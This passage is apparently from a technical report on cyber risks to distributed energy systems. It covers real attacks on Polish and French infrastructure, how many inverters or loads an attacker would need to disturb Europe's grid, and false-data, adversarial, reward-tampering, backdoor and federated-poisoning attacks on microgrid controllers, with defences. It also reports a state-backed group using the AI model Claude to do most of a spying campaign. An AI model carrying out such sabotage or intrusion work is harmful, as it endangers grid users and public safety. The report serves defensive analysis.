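The wind farm had a mobile router with a SIM card for a private network that the local grid operator used to communicate with its sites. The attackers got from the farm's gateway into the router, and from there into the private network. There they found a controller at the heat-and-power plant that still had its default password and was also connected to the plant's control system. They explored the plant's systems for about a week. On 29 December they stopped its industrial controllers, which shut down a steam turbine and the water treatment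 system. Staff restored the controllers from backups, and none of the plant's 50,000 heat customers lost supply.

The operator had required sites to send their data over a restricted type of link, but had set no rules for the router's administration page. The private network also let any device on it connect to any other. CERT Polska surveyed other users of such networks and found this arrangement common in Poland, and believes it is common in other countries too. Its first recommendation is to stop devices on these networks from connecting to each other unless they need to.

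If a utility gave each of the hundred separately controlled hospitals in the earlier example a SIM card on the same open network, a break-in at the least careful one could spread to the others, even though their microgrids look independent.

CERT Polska found that the attackers' servers and routers largely matched those of a group that Cisco calls Static Tundra, which the FBI links to Russia's security service, the FSB. CERT Polska could not determine whether another Russian group, Sandworm, which has previously attacked Ukraine's grid, took part.

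### The refrigerator attacks of October and November 2026

On the night of 11 October 2026, attackers changed the settings of refrigeration systems at around 700 French grocery stores, mostly by setting freezers to defrost. DomainTools Investigations' *European Refrigeration Systems Cyber Sabotage* (2026) describes a supermarket in Gradignan, near Bordeaux, where an eight-hour defrost cycle raised the temperature to about 50 °C. Martin's *France blames Iran for fridge cyberattacks, says some caused fires* (2026) reports that French authorities also counted at least 15 fires.

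Three weeks later the same thing happened in at least eleven other European countries. The second wave hit fewer stores in each country, with more than 50 in Belgium and over a dozen across Ireland, Estonia, the Netherlands and Luxembourg (Martin, 2026, *Second wave of suspected cyberattacks hits supermarket freezers across Europe*). A Belgian installation company knew of about 20 affected units among the hundreds it manages. Its chief executive said most of its customers had moved to a secure connection after the French attack (Zorz, 2026, *Second wave of refrigeration cyberattacks hits European supermarkets*). The Swedish chain Ica said its affected stores had connections outside its central network. Both companies' statements suggest that simple protection worked where people had installed it, though both companies have an interest in saying so.

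Investigators disagree about how the attackers got control. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, points to flaws in the controllers' management pages, which stores had left open to the internet. DomainTools blames default passwords and settings, and calls the method "trivial". Both explanations could be right, since the attacks involved several brands. In August, Refindustry's *Danfoss, Copeland and Trane address controller security vulnerabilities* had described 23 flaws in one Copeland product line, but nobody has shown that the attackers used them. Danfoss and Copeland said the devices hit in France were mainly discontinued models that no longer got security updates.

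It is also unclear who was responsible. France blames Shahid Kaveh, a cyber unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, for the October attack, but its report does not cover November. Two pro-Russian groups have claimed responsibility, but the details they gave were already public. Romania's cybersecurity director doubts that a state was involved.

ANSSI found the same hackers targeting equipment at several small French hydroelectric plants at the time of the October attack, causing moderate disruption. US agencies had already warned in July, in *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), about attacks on industrial controllers in the water and energy sectors. A few of those attacks disrupted operations.

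The refrigerator attacks are probably a better guide than the Polish ones to what could happen to home batteries. In Poland the attackers mostly destroyed communication equipment, and the machines behind it kept running. The refrigerator attacks were worse because the refrigerators carried out the attackers' commands. "Defrost" is a normal command for a refrigerator, as "discharge at full power" is for a battery, and the device cannot detect that the wrong person sent it. Someone monitoring the system may not notice either, because routine maintenance produces similar records.

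An independent check can catch what the controller misses. The November attackers also reached cold stores at three sites of France's national blood service, where a separate monitoring system raised the alarm before any medical products spoiled. Neither that system nor the attack involved machine learning. The Polish attackers did not need a flaw in a learned controller either, because even a perfectly trained one behind the same gateway, with the same password, would have been just as easy to switch off.

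### Is 3 GW enough?

DNV's simulations suggest that an attacker who compromised 3 GW of solar power could have "significant implications" for Europe's grid. If a home inverter delivers 5 kW, that takes

600,000 × 5 kW = 3,000,000 kW = 3 GW

The attacker must control 600,000 home inverters if all of them are running at full power. At 60 percent of full power, the attacker needs a million, and at night no number of solar inverters is enough unless they have batteries. However, 600,000 home inverters amount to less than 4 percent of the 80 GW attributed to Huawei under DNV's assumption.

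EU rules make continental Europe's grid operators hold enough fast reserves to cover a sudden loss of exactly 3 GW, about the output of two large nuclear reactors. The reserves have to be fully active when the frequency is 0.2 Hz off target, so they provide 15 GW for each hertz. If they acted alone, losing 2.66 GW would lower the frequency by

2.66 / 15 ≈ 0.18 Hz

A 3 GW loss happened in 2023, when two French nuclear units tripped together. The frequency fell only to about 49.88 Hz, according to SolarPower Europe, probably because other power stations and the load also responded. Automatic load shedding in continental Europe starts at 49 Hz, so judged by frequency alone, a single loss of that size on an ordinary day should not cut off any customers.

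DNV's main worry is voltage. If many inverters in one region switch at the same moment from absorbing reactive power to producing it, the voltage jumps, and protective relays may disconnect other generators nearby. The blackout in Spain and Portugal makes this plausible. Only about 2 GW of generation tripped in the 22 seconds before the two countries began to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe, and the grid was already in trouble. The location of the capacity and the voltage at the time can evidently matter more than the total capacity.

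The claim is hard to rate as more than plausible because DNV put its scenarios and detailed results in a confidential appendix. The public version omits how concentrated the 3 GW has to be and how often the simulated grid collapsed. SolarPower Europe has reasons to want industry-wide security rules, but no obvious reason to exaggerate the danger of its own members' products.

An attacker can also do more damage than a random fault by choosing a vulnerable moment, such as a sunny holiday with low demand, when few conventional power stations are running, and by striking again before the reserves recover. Slower reserves normally take around 15 minutes to relieve the fast ones, so if a second loss of 3 GW came five minutes after the first, much of the protection would already be used up.

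### Switching many loads at once

Adding 3 GW of demand disturbs the grid's frequency as much as losing 3 GW of generation. An attacker could therefore switch on air conditioners, water heaters or car chargers, which are more numerous than inverters and work at night. Adding 3 GW would take about 270,000 car chargers drawing 11 kW each, all plugged into cars that aren't fully charged. Switching the loads on and off in time with one of the grid's natural oscillations could in theory do more damage than switching the same loads on once.

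Researchers have argued about whether this would work since 2018, when Saleh Soltan, Prateek Mittal and Vincent Poor published *BlackIoT*. In one of their simulations, raising demand by 1 percent across the Polish grid of summer 2008 started a cascade that cut off 86 percent of the load. They estimated that about 210,000 air conditioners could add that much demand, roughly 0.2 GW.

Bing Huang, Alvaro Cardenas and Ross Baldick replied in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy* (2019) with a model of a North American regional grid that had more than 5,000 buses and represented protective equipment in much more detail. In this model, attacks of this kind could force load shedding or split the grid, but the protection prevented a complete blackout in a wide range of cases.

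Cardenas then partly reopened the question in *MaDIoT 2.0* (2022), written with Tohid Shekari and Raheem Beyah. They argued that the earlier result assumed a fairly naive attacker, and that one who knew where and when the grid was close to instability could do considerably more harm by switching devices only at those places and times.

Much of the disagreement between the published estimates is therefore about how much the attacker knows. Finding a grid's weak points requires data that operators try to keep private, but finding the devices is easier because a manufacturer's cloud often stores the address of each one. The estimates also measure different things, so the lowest figure should not be read as a threshold for Europe.

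| Estimate | Capacity | Claimed effect | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BlackIoT* | about 0.2 GW of load | cascade across Poland | simulation of the 2008 grid |
| *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy* | several sizes of attack | load shedding or a split, but usually no complete blackout | simulation with detailed protection |
| SolarPower Europe | 3 GW of solar | significant disturbance in continental Europe | simulation, details confidential |
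| Willem Westerhof, 2017 | several GW of solar | large-scale outages | reasoning from installed capacity |

SecurityWeek reported that Westerhof, a Dutch security researcher, found flaws in SMA inverters and pointed out that Europe then had over 90 GW of solar power. Europe had about 337 GW by 2024, so the same share of its inverters now represents almost four times as much power. None of the four estimates comes from a real event, and no attack on household loads or inverters is publicly known to have caused a blackout.

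An attacker needs to control far less load to disrupt an islanded microgrid. Ocracoke's microgrid could remotely control about 175 thermostats and 50 water heaters. If each thermostat runs a 3 kW air conditioner and each heater draws 4.5 kW, they draw 750 kW together, a quarter of the output of the island's 3 MW generator. A quarter of continental Europe's demand would be many tens of gigawatts. However, the attack on Ocracoke would affect only one small island.

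A microgrid that disconnects from the main grid can still be online, but a long blackout may well take down the local internet, so a patient attacker would act before the blackout. Quietly changing the islanding settings of a whole fleet in May could leave hundreds of microgrids unable to disconnect when a hurricane arrived in September. Their owners would probably find out only then, unless they tested islanding regularly.

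### Open systems, known flaws and unexplained radios

Security news tends to mix four kinds of finding: a system is visible from the internet, it has a flaw, a researcher has shown that the flaw can be exploited, or an attacker has exploited it. Only the last is an attack, and each kind is much rarer than the one before.

Visibility is the weakest of these. *Researchers find almost 8,000 European solar energy systems exposed to internet cyberattacks* (Casey, 2026) reports that the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre and the company Modat found 7,942 solar and wind systems in Europe that anyone could reach over the internet. They call this a lower bound because they counted only systems that they could definitely link to commercial plants. A "system" could be anything from one panel to the software for an entire solar park, so the count cannot be converted into gigawatts. A reachable login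 page may be quite safe if it has a good password, but the Poland and refrigerator cases give reason to doubt that the passwords are good. DNV's inspections also found default usernames and passwords "very common" at every type of solar plant.

Flaws are more serious, and the security company Forescout found 46 of them in products from Sungrow, Growatt and SMA, according to CISO Community's *Global solar power infrastructure at risk of remote sabotage*. The most worrying were in Growatt's cloud and could have let hackers alter customers' devices. *A Practical Analysis of Cyber-Physical Attacks Against Solar Photovoltaic Generation in Europe*, published in May 2026, describes flaws in inverters from Siemens, Ingeteam and Fimer, all large European suppliers. It puts the number of affected inverters in the tens of thousands and their capacity in the tens of gigawatts.

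Those two figures imply that a typical affected inverter is far larger than a household one, perhaps around 1 MW. It would take 3,000 inverters of that size to make up 3 GW, or 600,000 rooftop ones. Large plants usually have better security, but an attacker would need to get into far fewer of them. The list of suppliers also shows that buying European equipment does not remove the problem.

The evidence for hidden communication parts is thinner. In May 2025 Reuters reported, in *Ghost in the machine? Rogue communication devices found in Chinese inverters*, that US experts had found undocumented communication devices, including mobile radios, in some Chinese inverters and batteries. Such a radio could bypass the owner's firewall. But Reuters relied on two unnamed people, who did not identify the manufacturers or say how many devices had been found. An undocumented radio could be a back door,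 or just a cheap standard module that the manufacturer left in the product. Outsiders can't tell which without a published examination of the hardware.

The same article reports that in November 2024 someone in China remotely disabled inverters in the United States and elsewhere. The inverters' ordinary connection was enough to do this, without a secret radio. The incident led to a commercial dispute between two suppliers, Sol-Ark and Deye. Reuters could not establish how many inverters stopped.

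### What AI has changed for attackers and defenders

The one clear sign of AI in these attacks is in the program that destroyed files at the Polish manufacturing company. According to CERT Polska, a language model probably wrote one section of it. That section's style differed from the rest of the program, and its comments made no sense. It seems to have been meant to destroy files faster by overwriting only about two-thirds of each one, but its method was much slower than overwriting everything.

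Newer systems are much more capable than that. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic described a spying campaign in which a Chinese state-backed group used its model Claude against about thirty organisations. By Anthropic's estimate, the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and the attackers succeeded in a small number of cases. A year later, a spokesperson for Belgium's cybersecurity centre told Martin that there had been "a huge rise" in flaws that people had used AI to find and exploit, mostly in the previous six months. The centre did not know whether AI had been used in the refrigerator attacks, and the attackers would have had little need for it if the passwords were still the factory ones.

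For fleets of small devices, AI's larger effect is probably to reduce the expert time an attack requires. Each model of inverter or battery has its own software, which a skilled person may need weeks to understand. An obscure product with 20,000 users was once safe partly because it wasn't worth an attacker's time. AI that can examine such software with little human effort removes that protection. It also makes it easier to explore thousands of slightly different sites, whose variety used to slow attackers down.

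Defenders can use the same ability. In the August 2025 final of a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and fixed 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. The average task cost about $152. A manufacturer could check every update this way before release, and a small utility could have AI read logs that its staff have no time to read. At the second Polish plant, such log checks might have revealed a week of unusual connections before the turbine stopped.

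But finding a flaw protects a device only if somebody then fixes it. A cloud provider can correct its own servers in an afternoon, while an inverter on a roof may go years without an update. DNV says updates are uncommon among low-cost manufacturers. The discontinued refrigerator controllers will never get one, and the Belgian installer said the affected units needed physical changes as well as new software. For such equipment, faster discovery mostly helps the attacker, and the practical defence is to take the device off the open internet.

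## False data and poisoned training in groups of controllers

An attacker who controls one inverter can disturb others without logging in to them, because the controllers in a microgrid act on each other's messages. False data injection means altering measurements or messages so that a controller acts on false information about the system. The averaging rule that many secondary controllers use is easy to attack because it accepts any numbers it receives. Learned controllers are vulnerable to the same attack, and an attacker can also tamper with their training.

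### One false value among five

Suppose five controllers, all connected to one another, repeatedly replace their own value with the average of all five. The values are voltage targets, written as multiples of the nominal voltage. Four honest controllers start at 1.00, and an attacker makes the fifth report 1.05 every time. After one step, each honest controller holds

(4 × 1.00 + 1.05) / 5 = 1.01

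and after the next, (4 × 1.01 + 1.05) / 5 = 1.018. Every step closes a fifth of the remaining gap, so after k steps the honest value is

x = 1.05 − 0.05 · 0.8ᵏ

It reaches 1.045 after ten steps and approaches 1.05. More honest controllers would only delay this. With 49 honest controllers and one compromised one, the gap closes by 2 percent per step, but the final value is still 1.05.

If the inverters of a 230 V microgrid follow these targets, the real voltage rises to 241.5 V. A simple electric heater then draws about 10 percent more power, which drains the microgrid's battery sooner. The heater's power grows with the square of the voltage. An attacker who reports 1.10 instead pushes the voltage to 253 V.

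Practical secondary controllers are harder to move, because at least one of them also steers towards a fixed target. Bidram, Poudel and colleagues (2020), in *Resilient and Cybersecure Distributed Control of Inverter-Based Islanded Microgrids*, use a rule of this form (leaving out the terms that share reactive power):

dVᵢ/dt = −c · [Σⱼ aᵢⱼ (vᵢ − vⱼ) + gᵢ (vᵢ − v*)]

Here Vᵢ is the inverter's voltage setting, vᵢ its measured voltage, v* the target and c the speed of the correction. The weight gᵢ is above zero for only one inverter. Suppose that inverter is honest and all the weights in use equal 1. With the fifth controller still reporting 1.05, the inverter that has the target settles at 1.036 (about 238 V) and the other three at 1.043 (about 240 V). Giving all four honest inverters the target would halve the original error, and they would settle at 1.025.

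A false reading from an inverter's own voltage sensor pushes the real voltage in the opposite direction. If the sensor reads 5 percent low, the controller raises the real voltage by about 5 percent to correct an error that does not exist, and its records show a normal voltage throughout.

### Discarding extreme values

A simple change to the averaging rule stops the attack. In *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, 2013), each controller discards up to F of the highest neighbour values above its own and up to F of the lowest below it before averaging, where F is the number of compromised neighbours the designer wants to tolerate. With F = 1, each honest controller in the example discards 1.05 and stays at 1.00, without having to identify the compromised neighbour.

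The rule also discards some honest values. If the four honest controllers start at 0.98, 0.99, 1.01 and 1.02, they settle at about 1.007 rather than their true average of 1.00. LeBlanc and colleagues prove only that the honest controllers eventually agree and always stay within their starting range, here 0.98 to 1.02.

This guarantee holds if no honest controller has more than F compromised neighbours and the network is (2F + 1)-robust. A network is r-robust if, for any two separate groups of controllers, at least one group contains a controller with at least r neighbours outside its group. When F is 1, the network must be 3-robust. Five fully connected controllers meet this requirement because the smaller of any two groups has at most two members, each with at least three neighbours outside the group. Four are too few because, if they are split into two pairs, each controller has only two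 neighbours outside its pair.

The condition is sufficient but not always necessary. *r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (2017) quotes a necessary and sufficient condition for a milder threat, in which at most F controllers in the whole network are compromised and each sends the same value to all its neighbours. Four fully connected controllers meet that condition for F = 1. But designers cannot simply relax the general requirement, because *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* (2022) notes that some 2F-robust networks fail to agree.

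On a sparse network, discarding neighbours' values can prevent agreement even without an attacker. The four inverters in the Aalborg experiment communicated in a ring. Suppose two adjacent inverters have the value 1.00 and the other two have 1.02. Each inverter then has one neighbour with the same value and one with a different value. It discards the different value, so its own never changes. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012) describes the same failure to agree between two large groups in which each member has many links within its own group but only one to the other.

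The rule can also discard the correct target. If only one inverter has the correct voltage target of 1.00 and the rest hold 1.02, each of the others discards 1.00 as the lowest value. According to *Maintaining Strong r-Robustness in Reconfigurable Multi-Robot Networks using Control Barrier Functions* (2024), following a leader safely requires a stricter property, strong (2F + 1)-robustness. For one compromised neighbour, at least three controllers must have the target.

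The method is therefore hard to use in a microgrid with few links. Connecting five controllers fully takes 10 links, while a ring takes five. Tolerating two compromised neighbours with full connection takes nine controllers and 36 links. *Competition-Based Resilience in Distributed Quadratic Optimization* (2022) adds that checking the robustness of a large network takes too much computation, and that someone has to guess the number of attackers in advance. In its simulation with sparse links and two attackers, controllers did better under a different rule, where each keeps giving some weight to its own starting value. If the honest controllers in the example gave half the weight to 1.00 at each step, they would settle at 1.008.

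Bidram and colleagues tried to make the discarding rule practical by adjusting the weights of the links. An inverter gives a neighbour's data full weight while the two inverters' voltage waves are nearly in step, and reduces the weight to zero as the waves drift apart. The controllers also raise the weights to keep the network well enough connected. They tested the method in simulations of two islanded microgrids.

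### Small errors chosen to mislead a learned controller

A controller with many inputs can be sensitive to errors too small to notice individually. Suppose its output depends on 20 voltage readings, each with a weight of either 0.5 or −0.5. Random errors of 1 percent mostly cancel and typically shift the output by about 0.022. But an attacker who raises every reading with a positive weight and lowers every reading with a negative one shifts it by

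20 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.10

which is more than four times as much. A conventional controller with fixed weights has this weakness too. In a neural network, the effective weights change with the readings, and Dini, Sheshyekani and Dagdougui, in *Securing Cyber-Physical LFC Systems*, warn that they can be very large.

An attacker who has a copy of the network can calculate which way to push each reading. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in one step:

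η = δ · sign(∇J)

where η is the change to the readings, δ the largest change allowed, and J a measure of how bad the controller's resulting choice is. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recalculates the direction after each one, and cuts back any change that exceeds δ.

*Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (Chung and Zhang, 2026) compared the two methods on a simulated 123-bus network. Once an hour, a central learned controller set 20 solar inverters, along with capacitors, transformer taps and batteries. The attacker knew the controller's entire neural network and could alter every voltage reading by up to 10 percent of nominal. The researchers then trained two more controllers on attacked readings, a defence called adversarial training. The table shows the number of voltages more than 5 percent from nominal over 50 simulated days.

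| How the controller was trained | No attack | FGSM attack | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 650 | 3,000 | 5,437 |
| Trained on FGSM attacks | not reported | 0 | 257 |
| Trained on PGD attacks | not reported | 0 | 0 |

PGD caused many more violations than FGSM while changing the readings less. It moved 44 percent of the readings it altered to the 10 percent limit, compared with 92 percent for FGSM. An alarm that responds only to large errors would therefore catch a smaller share of the readings altered by PGD, the more damaging attack.

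The zeros in the table are encouraging, but the test attacks were the same strength as those in training, so the results do not show what an error of 15 percent would do. The ordinary controller was also weak, allowing 650 violations with no attack and learning more slowly than the other two, so some of the improvement probably comes from better training in general. More often, robustness makes normal operation less efficient. *Adversarially Robust Reinforcement Learning for Energy Management in Microgrids with Voltage Regulation* (2026) describes earlier methods as giving up everyday efficiency for protection in the worst case. Its own method is meant to reduce that loss by training mainly against errors that would change the controller's decision.

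Errors in one controller's data can disrupt other controllers that received correct data. Dini and colleagues simulated a 39-bus transmission grid in which three learned controllers each regulate the frequency of one area. Small random errors in the first area's frequency and power-exchange readings badly disrupted control in that area and also worsened it in the other two. The effect lasted several seconds after the attack ended, because one of the controller's inputs is a running total of past errors. Conventional frequency controllers generally keep such a total too.

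As a defence, they retrained the controllers for 100 simulated runs on readings altered in the most harmful direction. The retrained controllers kept frequency deviations small during an attack on all three areas. However, this attack again used random errors, which are easier to withstand than the errors chosen for the retraining.

Few attackers would have a copy of the controller's neural network, but some attacks don't require one. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025), in *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied attackers who could only record and slightly alter what the agents observe. After collecting just 1,000 samples, the attackers seriously damaged the agents' teamwork by making their observations disagree with one another. None of the tasks involved a power grid, but if the result carries over, an attacker would need about two days of readings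 from controllers that act every three minutes.

### Altered commands

An attacker can also alter the controller's commands rather than its readings. *Vulnerability Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Distributed Secondary Voltage Control in Microgrids* (Taher and Sarwat, 2026) simulated both attacks on a 14-bus islanded microgrid with six inverter-based sources and cooperating learned controllers. The controllers worked satisfactorily in normal conditions, but false measurements and altered voltage commands each disrupted their coordination and made the microgrid unstable.

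The result for altered commands is weak evidence against learned controllers in particular, because no controller, learned or conventional, can hold a voltage if an attacker replaces its commands on the way to the inverter. Training on false readings does not address this. The direct defence is for the inverter to check a digital signature on each command and refuse values outside a safe range.

Attackers can also target droop settings. In the earlier two-inverter island, the larger inverter carries 60 kW of a 90 kW load. If an attacker cuts the smaller inverter's droop slope to a quarter of its setting, the smaller one, rated at 50 kW, has to supply 60 kW. Extreme slopes can also make the inverters oscillate against each other. In *Destabilizing attack and robust defense for inverter-based microgrids*, Wang and Pal (2023) used reinforcement learning to find the smallest changes in droop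 settings that would destabilise a microgrid, and then to train a defence against them. They tested this in simulations with four and ten inverters.

### Tampering with rewards and planting triggers

An attacker can also corrupt a learned controller's training, which depends on the rewards recorded in its data. In the earlier battery example, a reward of −2 gave the critic a target of −26.75. If an attacker changes the recorded reward to +8, the target becomes −16.75. The program then raises its estimate for an action that should have been penalised and adjusts the controller towards choosing it.

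The harm from reward tampering depends on the controller. The controllers in the typhoon study responded only weakly to changes in the penalty for load shedding, so an attacker who cut it to a tenth might achieve little. Reversing its sign, so that shedding earned a reward, would probably do much more harm. Reward tampering works only during training or retraining, unless the controller keeps learning in use.

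A backdoor is a hidden trigger planted during training. The attacker adds examples that pair a rare combination of readings with a high reward for a harmful action, such as discharging a battery at full power. The trained controller behaves normally until those readings appear, and the attacker can produce them later by injecting false data.

Ordinary testing is unlikely to find the trigger. Suppose the trigger requires four independent readings to fall within narrow ranges, and each does so 1 percent of the time. All four will do so together by chance once in 100 million steps, on average. A controller that acts every three minutes would take about 570 years to run that many.

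*Impact Analysis of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Wide-Area Microgrid Control* (2025), from a US national laboratory, simulated several of these attacks on an islanded microgrid. A deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the value of each available action and picks the highest, kept the microgrid's voltage and frequency stable. Triggered backdoors and tampered rewards significantly degraded control without setting off conventional monitoring. Large false readings completely prevented the controller from observing the microgrid's state, but were easier for operators to detect. Attacks on several channels at once did severe damage and briefly made voltage and frequency unstable.

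Adversarial training is a poor defence against a backdoor because it covers small changes around normal readings, and the trigger may lie far outside that range. The owner's best protection is to control who can add training data, record where the data came from, and retrain from a clean copy after a break-in. A run-time safeguard that limits the battery's output would reduce the damage whatever the trigger is.

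### Catching false data

Anomaly detection is the usual defence against false measurements. The simplest checks look for readings of unusual size, while better ones test whether the readings fit the laws of physics. For example, the power on a line is roughly the difference in voltage angle between its ends divided by the line's reactance. If an attacker raises a flow reading without changing the angle readings, the readings no longer fit this relation.

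An attacker who knows a line's reactance can make false readings of its angle difference and power flow agree. If the reactance is 0.10, adding 0.02 to the angle difference and 0.2 to the flow keeps the two consistent. One countermeasure, moving target defence, is to change the grid itself. If the operator has secretly used a device on the line to raise its reactance to 0.12, an extra 0.02 of angle should add only 0.167 to the flow, and the discrepancy of 0.033 reveals the attack.

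*Byzantine-Resilient Federated Multi-Agent Optimization Framework for Cyber-Secure Interconnected Microgrids* (Peivand and Nosratabadi, 2026) combines this idea with a detector that raises an alarm when enough of four statistical tests agree. Its learned controllers also adjust battery output and power exchanges, and can island a microgrid under attack. The simulations used four linked microgrids, based on either a 30-bus or a 118-bus test network.

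The detector caught about 55 percent of attacked time steps. It caught most attacks built to fit the physics, but only 4 to 11 percent of the time steps in cruder attacks on a few readings. Those cruder attacks lasted several steps, though, and the detector flagged at least 95 percent of them at some point. It raised false alarms in 1.4 percent of normal steps on the smaller network and 14.2 percent on the larger one.

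In these simulations, attacks were under way at least 45 percent of the time. Real attacks are far rarer, so a much larger share of alarms would be false. If an attack affected one step in 10,000, the detector would raise about 250 false alarms for every correct one, even at the lower false-alarm rate. On the larger network, 22 percent of the 4,649 islanding events happened when there was no attack. An attacker who discovers what sets off the alarm could trigger it to disconnect a microgrid at will.

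### When several sites train one model

Microgrid owners who do not want to share their data can still train a controller together through federated training. Each site trains a copy of a neural network on its own data and sends only the resulting parameter changes to a server. The server combines the changes and returns the result to every site.

If the server uses a plain average, one compromised site can control the result, much as one controller moved the other four. Suppose three honest sites send changes of 0.10, 0.11 and 0.13 for a parameter, and a compromised fourth sends −5. The average is −1.165. A trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values before averaging, which gives 0.105, close to the honest sites' average of 0.113.

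In an early test of federated control in microgrids, *Resilient Control of Networked Microgrids using Vertical Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Mukherjee, Hossain and colleagues, 2023) trained controllers for three linked microgrids to counter attacks on inverter voltage settings. Each controller adds a correction to the setting the inverter receives, so if an attacker lowers the setting by 0.06, the controller should add about 0.06 back. The sites kept their measurements private and combined their critics by plain averaging.

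The team then moved the trained controllers to a "hardware-in-the-loop" test bed, which ran them in real time against a much more detailed model than the one used for training. The inverters and the network were still simulated. When an attack lowered the settings of all three grid-forming inverters at once, the learned controllers kept the microgrids' voltages within bounds. Without them, the microgrids lost stability. All three sites took part honestly, so the test did not show what a malicious participant could do.

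Peivand and Nosratabadi designed a defence against poisoned updates. Their server combines the sites' updates using a trimmed mean, which discards extreme values, and gives more weight to sites with high rewards and few false alarms. In a poisoning test, this reduced the error in the combined update by 98.6 percent compared with plain averaging. But the poisoned updates were 22 to 131 times the size of normal ones, and a harmful update of ordinary size would be much harder to catch.

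The mathematical guarantee requires that fewer than a quarter of the sites are malicious. The simulation used four microgrids, so the guarantee allows no malicious sites there, and tolerating one would take at least five microgrids. The weights are also a weakness because each site reports its own reward and detection score, so a compromised site could claim excellent results and gain influence.

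Even with trimming, an attacker could bias training gradually. In the four-site example, the compromised site can choose updates that put the trimmed mean anywhere between 0.105 and 0.12. A bias that small hardly matters in one round, but the simulated sites exchanged updates for 100 rounds, and the honest sites' training may not correct all of it.

### Are learned controllers more fragile?

The most direct comparison found the opposite. In *Adversarial Robustness of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Secondary Control* (2023), Shereen, Kazari and Dán of KTH in Stockholm attacked learned and conventional voltage controllers in the same simulated microgrid, which had four sources and a nominal voltage of 380 V. They described their work as the first study of false data attacks on learned secondary control in microgrids.

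The attacker knew the layout, the line data and the droop settings, and could alter every voltage reading by up to 38 V and every frequency reading by up to 0.6 Hz. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train attacks against each controller, then tried every attack on every controller. The learned controllers were trained with PPO and A2C.

| Controller | Voltage deviation, attack trained on that controller | Voltage deviation, worst attack tested |
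|---|---|---|
| Conventional, using neighbours' data | 63 V | 64 V |
| Conventional, discarding extreme values | 51 V | 51 V |
| Learned (A2C) | 26 V | 34 V |
| Learned (PPO) | 18 V | 25 V |

Even random errors disturbed the conventional controller more than trained attacks disturbed the learned ones. For almost all the controllers, altering the readings of two sources did nearly as much harm as altering all four.

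The comparison favours the learned controllers, because they used only their own voltage and frequency readings, so a false value at one source could not reach the others through messages. The conventional controller with the discarding rule is a fairer comparison, because its network was not robust enough for the rule to work as intended, and in practice it also used only local readings. It still deviated about twice as far as the PPO controller.

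Some of the remaining difference may arise because the conventional controllers were also designed to share reactive power, while the learned ones were rewarded only for keeping the voltage near nominal. The conventional rule also keeps adjusting until the reading matches the target, so it responds fully to a false reading. A learned rule that responds only partly to an error is less affected by false readings, but it may also correct real errors less fully.

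The attacks on the learned controllers were probably not the worst possible. The attack trained against the PPO controller moved the voltage by 18 V, but one trained against a conventional controller moved the same voltage by 25 V, so the search had missed a stronger attack. Shereen and colleagues suggest that the learned controllers' randomness makes it harder to train an attack against them. A better training method might overcome that difficulty.

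This evidence suggests that learned controllers are not always easier to mislead than rules written by engineers. But it comes from one simulated microgrid with four sources, so it cannot show that learned controllers are safer in general, and the worst attack still pushed the best controller outside a 5 percent voltage band. Attackers can also corrupt a learned controller's training, and the KTH comparison did not include such attacks. An engineer's written rule has no rewards to tamper with, but an attacker who can change its code could also plant a trigger in it.

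### What the simulations leave out

Many grid simulators represent voltages and currents as smooth waves and leave out the fast switching inside inverters. Mukherjee and colleagues point out that this can miss some fast dynamics, and their more detailed test bed calculated the grid's state every 50 microseconds. Chung and Zhang's controller acted once an hour, so their results cannot show whether an attack would make inverters oscillate within a second. The KTH runs lasted only 1.2 seconds, too short for an operator to notice anything or for a battery to run low.

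Physical experiments are rarer. *Vulnerability Identification and Remediation of FDI Attacks in Islanded DC Microgrids* (2022) tested its defence experimentally and accounted for communication delays and changing loads. It studied direct-current microgrids, which have no frequency to control. The discarding rule also needs testing with late messages, because LeBlanc and colleagues' model assumes that all the controllers update at the same time.

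Most of these studies also give the attacker enough access for a simpler attack. Someone who can alter every voltage reading in a microgrid may well be able to switch off its inverters, as attackers did with refrigerators. False data is more useful to an attacker who wants to stay hidden. If the charge reading of a 2 MWh battery is too high by 20 percent of its capacity, nobody may notice for months while the main grid is up. But in an outage, a microgrid with a 200 kW load would lose power two hours earlier than its operators expected.

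## How controllers that work alone fail together

Controllers can also fail together without an attack, even when each one works as designed. A rule that works for one device can be dangerous when a million devices follow it, and engineers who test devices one at a time may never see the problem. Devices can all respond to the same signal at once, overreact to one another's corrections, or learn behaviour that works only while the other devices' behaviour stays the same.

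### Germany's 50.2 Hz rule

In 2005 and 2006 Germany began to require generators on its low-voltage networks, including rooftop solar panels, to switch off immediately if the grid's frequency reached 50.2 Hz. The rule was sensible for a single house, because switching off a generator helps lower a high frequency, and solar panels supplied very little of Germany's electricity at the time.

By 2012 Germany had about 31 GW of solar power, roughly 70 percent of it on low-voltage networks. Döring, whose consultancy Ecofys investigated the rule for the grid operators, the solar industry and the government, writes that 14 GW could have switched off together in the worst case. *Grid-related ancillary services*, from Germany's economics ministry (BMWi), gives a figure of around 9 GW.

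Continental Europe's fast reserves could not have covered a loss of even 9 GW. At 50.2 Hz they have already withdrawn 3 GW, and by 49.8 Hz they have added 3 GW, so the full swing offsets a loss of 6 GW. Losing 9 GW would leave the grid 3 GW short, and losing 14 GW would leave it 8 GW short. The frequency would keep falling until other power stations and a drop in load made up the difference, or until load shedding began at 49 Hz.

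Germany's grid frequency reached 50.2 Hz during the Italian blackout of 2003 and again during a European disturbance in 2006, when the country had much less solar power. Engineers later found the problem by calculation, and it is not known to have caused a blackout.

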